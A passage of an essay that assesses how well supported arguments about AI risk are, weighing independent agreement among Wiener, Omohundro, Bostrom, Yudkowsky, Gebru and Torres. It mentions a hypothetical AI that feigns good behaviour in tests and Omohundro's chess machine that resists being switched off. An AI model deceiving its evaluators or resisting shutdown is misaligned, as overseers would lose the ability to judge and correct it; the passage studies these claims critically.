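| Good behaviour in tests may be a pretence | Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010; Bostrom, 2014 | they had argued since 1998 | one |

The idea that people will struggle to contain a cleverer machine has the best independent support. The three general arguments have much less, so they have to be judged mainly on their reasoning.

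Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it by different reasoning. In a passage that Harris quotes, Wiener thought that intelligence and obedience conflict because a clever slave insists on doing things his own way. Omohundro's chess machine resists control because it would win fewer games if it were switched off. Both men expected machines to be hard to control, but Wiener was reasoning from human pride, which most later writers on AI risk have told people to ignore, so his agreement with them is weaker support for their conclusion than it appears.

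Agreement from Bostrom's critics may be better evidence for the risk arguments than agreement from his supporters. Gebru and Torres reject the movement he came from, but they also doubt that tests could show a general AI to be safe. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, as Yudkowsky does, though for different reasons. Torres had read the longtermists and once agreed with them, so did not reach these views entirely independently. But Torres now considers their ideology dangerous, and so has little reason to agree with them out of loyalty.
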